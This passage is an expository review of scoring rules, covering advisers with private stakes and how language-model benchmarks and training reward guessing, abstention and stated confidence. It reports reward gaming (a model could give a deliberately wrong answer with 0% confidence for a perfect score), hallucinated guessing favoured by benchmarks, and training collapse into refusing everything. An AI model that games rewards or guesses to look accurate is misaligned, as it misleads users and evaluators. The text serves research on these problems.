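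Such rules cannot give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal anything about the recommended project beyond its expected value. Risky and Solid both earn her 0.25, so she loses nothing by reporting the correct average return but misstating the risk. If she could earn more from Solid than from Risky, she would also prefer Solid to a project with a slightly higher average return than Risky, and the firm would get bad advice. All projects with the same average return must therefore give an honest adviser the same expected score. This makes G flat across them, and without curvature there is no penalty for reporting one as another. A firm that needs to know its chance of losing everything has to find out in some other way.

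A firm might need only a recommendation, not the forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) showed that a decision maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without choosing at random. This works for a broad class of the decision maker's preferences, including a preference for the highest expected value. Both results assume a risk-neutral adviser. An adviser with square-root utility and no other wealth who received a fixed gift of shares would recommend Steady over Risky, because she values a sure 40 more than an even chance of 100.

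### Advisers who care about the decision

The advisers discussed so far care about the decision only because it affects their scores. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier considers an adviser who also has a private interest in the decision. A company's strategy chief asks a division head for the chance of high demand for a new product and will develop the product if she reports at least 50%. She believes the chance is 40%, but development would give her division more influence, which is worth 0.3 points of score to her.

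| Report | Decision | Expected quadratic score | Private benefit | Total | Total if the company deducts 0.3 for development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Abandon | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | **0.76** |
| 0.5 | Develop | 0.75 | 0.3 | **1.05** | 0.75 |

Reporting 50% lowers her expected score by only 0.01 and gains her 0.3. Even a risk-neutral agent misreports here because her report changes what she receives, whereas in the earlier farmer example an outside stake led only a risk-averse agent to misreport.

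Boutilier's remedy is to pay the adviser by a proper scoring rule, minus her private benefit from the decision her report brings about. He proved that every proper payment scheme for such an adviser has this form. If the benefit depends on whether demand turns out high or low, the deduction must too. Instead of deducting her benefit, the company could pay her an extra 0.3 whenever it abandons a product. This has the same effect on her report and makes her more willing to take part, but it costs the company more.

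The company has to know how much she values each decision. If its estimate is wrong by 0.01, she can gain at most 0.01 by changing the decision, while misreporting by d lowers her expected quadratic score by d². So she never misreports by more than 0.1, and she has a reason to lie only if her belief is within 0.1 of the threshold. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and shows that the designer can tighten them by using a rule with more curvature near the threshold, where a false report can change the decision.

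His model also requires the company to observe demand whatever it decides. That is reasonable for the price of oil or the size of next year's harvest, but demand for a product that the company never makes is harder to measure. The division head's forecast may then go untested, like the forecast for the developer whom the manager didn't hire.

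## Language models graded and trained with penalties

Most tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the no-penalty rule, so "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that this rule helps explain why models still hallucinate, that is, confidently state plausible falsehoods.

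Some guess always has a better expected score than abstaining under this rule, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose training data, designs and training methods, so they tend to keep whatever makes a model guess. This selection favors guessing even if the model doesn't weigh expected scores itself.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues asked each question once without instructions and once with an instruction to guess when unsure. The last column is the score each model would get if each wrong answer lost 1 point.

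| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | **−0.05** |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | **0.21** | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | **0.22** | **−0.55** |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 0.20 | −0.59 |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy, although it is wrong more than three times as often. GPT-5-mini scores higher only when both models have to guess. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 percentage points. A penalty of slightly more than 0.1 points per wrong answer would have cancelled the gain.

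Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations behind four popular leaderboards to see how common the no-penalty rule is. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there a guess might score higher. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

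Better models will not remove the problem entirely, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Errors also have a statistical cause. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text makes errors at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain on such questions, but abstaining lowers its accuracy score if some of its guesses would have been right.

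### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors in the main tests and telling the model about the penalty. They call a question an open rubric if it states how it scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. One version tells the model to abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right and gives 75% credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. A 2025 preprint of the paper misprints this penalty as 2. With an open rubric, the same model can guess on a quiz and abstain where errors are heavily penalized.

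They then tested whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 they tried this check on SimpleQA with four leading models. The table shows the results for questions that did not state a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

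| Model | Right / wrong without the check | Right / wrong with the check | Penalty above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.30 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The last column gives the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. These ratios show that a penalty of just over half a point per wrong answer would make the check worthwhile for every model.

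Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with open rubrics. The next table gives average scores on the penalty scale, where a model that always abstains scores 0. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes the figures for penalties of 3 and 9 from Kalai and colleagues' paper, and the table uses those quoted figures.

| Model | L = 0, without / with a second answer | L = 1, without / with the check | L = 3, without the check | L = 9, without the check |
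|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / **0.73** | 0.46 / **0.55** | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / **0.51** | 0.18 / **0.30** | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / **0.51** | 0.22 / **0.26** | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 / **0.47** | 0.14 / **0.17** | −0.20 | −1.01 |

With open rubrics, the remedy improved every model's score at all four penalties, including zero. Because the rubric at zero instructs the model never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues used a different remedy there and had the model choose the better of its two answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61 with the remedy used at the other penalties and rose to 0.73 with the one used at zero. A developer could also use the latter on an ordinary accuracy test, but it would not lead the model to abstain when it is unsure.

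The results for a penalty of 1 are better evidence, because the procedure was the same with and without an open rubric. The check raised all four scores in both cases, so even a penalty not stated to the model would encourage a developer to adopt the check. Stating the penalty also raised the scores of the models without the check by 0.03 to 0.20.

At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored worse than if it had always abstained, so fewer than 75% of its answers were right at a penalty of 3 and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four, had the lowest score at a penalty of 9. It scored −1.50, which means it answered at least 17% of the questions incorrectly. Baldiga's human subjects, by contrast, abstained too often.

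Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model could do well under open rubrics and still guess in everyday use. A test that doesn't state its rule could measure whether a model can judge for itself how much an error matters. A made-up meaning for an acronym, for example, does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. But an examiner would have to decide how serious each error is, which is difficult and subjective.

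### Whether models follow the stated rule

A model can score below zero because it compares its confidence with the threshold but is overconfident, or because it doesn't use the threshold at all. Changing the threshold helps to distinguish these causes, because a model that uses the threshold should abstain more as it rises. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more, but other researchers have found little or no response to the threshold.

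In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They told the models in the prompt that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, and asked for each model's confidence in its answer. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the confidence needed for answering to have a higher expected score than abstaining rose from 9% to 99%, but the models' abstention rates barely changed.

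Their stated confidence barely changed either, which is reasonable, since a larger penalty is no reason to revise a belief. But their decisions were often inconsistent with that confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, although it needed at least 91% to justify answering. Only 19% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. Across the ten models, this share ranged from 12% to 62%.

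Wang and colleagues also decided for the models whether to abstain, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. This improved every model's score at high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, but all ten still scored below a policy of always abstaining, because they were sometimes very confident and wrong. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain had a negligible effect.

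Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, reached a similar result with 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. In the prompt, they stated the penalty, allowed abstention and asked the models to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four small open models, which anyone can download and run. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Moon asked short factual questions and varied the threshold stated in the prompt and whether an extra line told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention on 500 questions.

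| Stated threshold | Abstention without the extra line | Abstention with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule implies that abstention should rise.

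Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but that limit cannot explain why it fell without the extra line. Moon also tried eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the line, four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and the higher threshold raised these rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With a 75% threshold, a request to keep replies short reduced abstention to 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", without any threshold, led to 55% abstention. A risk-neutral agent who understood the rule would not respond to such changes. By contrast, the wording in Krawczyk's field experiment did not affect how often students answered.

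### Why the studies differ

The three main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | What the prompt states | Questions | Effect of a higher threshold or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models | When to abstain, and the credit for it | Factual | More abstention |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, several of them smaller versions | Points for each result | Mostly reasoning and expert knowledge | Almost none |
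| Moon | Twelve versions of four small open models | When to abstain, and the credit for it | Factual | Slightly less abstention |

The wording of the prompts may explain much of the contrast between the first two studies. Kalai and colleagues told the model when to abstain. In RiskEval, the model had to work out the threshold from the points, and the prompt also asked for its "best answer", which might have discouraged abstention. The instruction at a threshold of zero, unlike the others, forbids abstention. Any rise in abstention between thresholds of zero and 50% could therefore come from obeying that instruction rather than from comparing a probability with the threshold. The increases between 50%, 75% and 90% are a better test of whether the model makes that comparison.

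Wording cannot explain Moon's result, since the prompt without the extra line matched Kalai and colleagues', so the models' ability is a more likely reason. Moon also ran four of the small models on 200 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. But ability alone cannot explain the findings, because Mohamadi and colleagues found that much larger models barely responded when the prompt stated only the points. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same leading models with both kinds of prompt on the same questions.

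Studies that Moon reviews suggest larger models respond to some extent. Kumaran and colleagues found that these models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not as the rule required. GPT-4o, for example, left 47% of questions unanswered at a threshold of only 10%. Zong and colleagues found that models responded far more to the credit for abstaining than to the penalty for errors, although the two are interchangeable for a risk-neutral agent.

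The studies also count abstentions differently. RiskEval extracts a final decision from each reply, while Moon used another language model to classify each reply as an attempt or an abstention. Under Moon's prompt without the extra line, 12.7% of replies were abstentions stated in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were abstentions not stated there. Counting only those stated in the first sentence would give lower abstention rates, especially for three of the four model families, which almost never stated their abstentions there.

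### What a high abstention rate can hide

A model can abstain often and still make poor decisions. One of Moon's models, the final version of OLMo 3 7B, abstained on 88% of the 200 SimpleQA questions at a threshold of 75%. It got the other 24 wrong. Its average score was −0.36, lower than that of any of the four leading models at the same penalty, although the question sets and graders were not identical.

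Comparing decisions on the same question across thresholds can reveal inconsistencies that abstention rates alone don't show. An agent whose beliefs stay the same should never abstain from a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, Moon's models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% in the worst case. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might itself have changed the model's beliefs.

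Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own chance of being right. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where perfect compliance scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 small models averaged 0.037. A model that shifted gradually from answering to abstaining could score well below 1 even with its thresholds in the right places, but most of these models also had their thresholds in the wrong places.

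Some models did better on this task than on real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points. A model that can apply a rule to a probability in the prompt may not apply it to its own uncertainty.

With the extra line, the small models' decisions were at least consistent. A model that followed the rule but underestimated its chances of being right, putting nearly all of them below 50%, would also abstain on almost everything at all three thresholds. Moon tested this by taking the decision away from the model. Moon first had it guess, then asked it in a separate prompt whether the guess was correct. Moon converted its judgement into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept the guess only if this probability was above the threshold. The scores below are on the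 penalty scale.

| Threshold | Answered: extra line / external threshold | Right among those answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.05 / **0.18** |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.05 / **0.01** |

At the 50% threshold, the models with the extra line lost many points by abstaining too often. At 90%, they answered slightly too often and scored worse than if they had always abstained. The difference at 75% is too small to be sure of. The external threshold reduces the number of answers as the threshold rises, but the extra line did not.

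This method works only if the conversion into probabilities suits the questions. For the table, Moon fitted the conversion to questions from the same test. When Moon fitted it to ordinary trivia and applied it to a set with many obscure facts, the method kept too many guesses at 75% and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

### Penalties as training rewards

If a stated penalty has little effect on a model's choices, developers can build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a program gives each a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer earns the same as "I don't know", just as it does on an accuracy test. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, instead gives 1 for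 a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer.

The first experiment trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different penalties on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, the error rate fell below 2%. These copies abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned something about which puzzles they could solve.

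The method also worked with the larger Qwen3.5-4B on harder problems from mathematics competitions. The next table shows three of the five copies, with scores calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | **0.89** | 0.77 | −0.25 |
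| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 0.88 | **0.81** | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.63 | 0.60 | **0.35** |

Among these three, each copy scores highest under the penalty it was trained with. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 loses only one percentage point of right answers while removing nearly half of the errors. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 gives 24.7 points fewer right answers and 3.5 points fewer errors than that one, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 7. When Mohamadi and colleagues compared all five copies, the one trained for a given penalty scored highest in three cases out of five, and neighbouring copies scored close to it in the other two.

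Keeping a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on all five penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separate copies. A model that ignored the prompt would do best by treating every penalty as the average, 3.6, and so using a confidence threshold of 78%. The trained model's behavior was close to this, and a copy trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than it did.

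Moon found a similar problem with a different kind of training, in which the model imitates examples of good decisions. OLMo 3 7B was trained on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of new questions at 50%. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold not used in training, but it answered only 17%. Training on four thresholds largely eliminated these reversals, but the learned caution still depended heavily on wording. When the prompt included a request for a short reply, the share of questions answered at a threshold of 75% by the model trained on two thresholds rose from 1% to more than 90%. The model trained on four thresholds also went back to answering almost everything.

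### Collapse into always abstaining

A heavy penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything. On the logic puzzles, the copy that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 learned to do this. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 95% likely to be right. Early in training, the model is wrong too often to reach that threshold, so "I don't know" has the higher expected reward on nearly every puzzle.

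The result was a failure of training. Always abstaining scores 0, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored an average of 0.56 under a penalty of 20, so the model was capable of a better policy.

The training method compares several replies to the same puzzle and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If every reply is "I don't know", they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing. So even if the model has become able to solve some puzzles, training can't reinforce correct answers unless the model sometimes tries.

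The copy trained with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed in the same way. About 80 steps into training, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, though it still abstained on more than 95% of the harder ones. A developer who stopped the training at step 80 would have thought the penalty far too high. Moon cites 2026 work by Che and colleagues, who found that training can collapse in this way when the model can abstain.

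These results suggest tracking both a model's average reward and how many questions it answers during training, and raising the penalty only once the model can solve a fair share of the problems. Mohamadi and colleagues did not test raising the penalty gradually, so the benefit of doing so is a conjecture.

### What happens after "I don't know"

An abstention is more useful if another model can then try the question. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics problem first to the copy trained with a penalty of 10, then to those trained with 5, 2, 1 and 0, and stopped at the first answer. This gave 90.0% right answers with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Asking the no-penalty copy 16 times and taking the most common answer gave 91.1%, but took about ten times as many attempts.

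The last copy in the chain, which has no penalty, almost never abstains, so it answers most of the problems that the earlier copies left unanswered. The full chain got 10.0% of problems wrong. Stopping before the last copy reduced this to 6.9%, with 88.5% right and 4.6% unanswered. Using the last copy therefore adds 1.4 percentage points of right answers and 3.1 of wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.46.

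Asking the same model again when it abstains can also help, because its replies vary. On the logic puzzles, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right on the first attempt. With up to 64 attempts, stopping at the first answer, it got 92.5% right. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its errors rose from about 3% to 7%. This is a clear improvement under a penalty of 1, but under a penalty of 5 the extra errors would outweigh the extra right answers.

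### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, so that users can apply their own thresholds. A natural reward would be the quadratic score of its stated confidence. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can influence the event it is forecasting. It could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and earn a perfect score.

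Damani and co-authors, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), avoid this by combining the quadratic score with a reward for being right. Let x be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the stated confidence. The reward is

x − (r − x)² = 2xr − r²,

because x² equals x when x is 0 or 1. This is the rule that made the engineer in the previous section want her project to succeed. The table gives expected rewards for a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

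| Reply | Quadratic score alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 60% confidence | 0.76 | **0.36** |
| Best answer, 90% confidence | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | **1** | 0 |

Like the engineer, the model does best to report its true confidence. It also gains from being right, so it should choose the most probable answer. Adding the same point to the logarithmic score would not work as well, because the most probable answer would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, which is still less than the reward of 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

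The combined reward also removes the need to choose a single penalty, because it covers every threshold from 0 to 1, as the quadratic score does. In theory, one model trained this way could serve a user who needs to be 50% sure and another who needs to be 95% sure.

Training a model for a particular penalty may work better than training it to state its confidence and then applying a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried the second approach on the mathematics problems, with a model trained in the style of Damani and co-authors. It did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty, but worse when they did, especially when the penalty was high. The quadratic score may be part of the reason, because it gives little weight to the difference between 90% and 99% confidence. With a penalty of 10, the decision to answer depends on whether the model is more than 91% sure.

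Training a model to state its confidence can also fail. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to imitate estimates of its chance of being right, using examples instead of rewards. Two of the three trained copies then gave a confidence of 29% for almost every answer, which is useless for deciding which answers to keep. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 14 different confidence values. With a threshold of 75% on its stated confidence, that model scored 0.07 on the penalty scale, but Moon trained only one copy.

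Even when a model states its confidence accurately, the user must still decide whether to rely on the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gives only wrong answers would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence in each. They suggest that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore warnings of low confidence.
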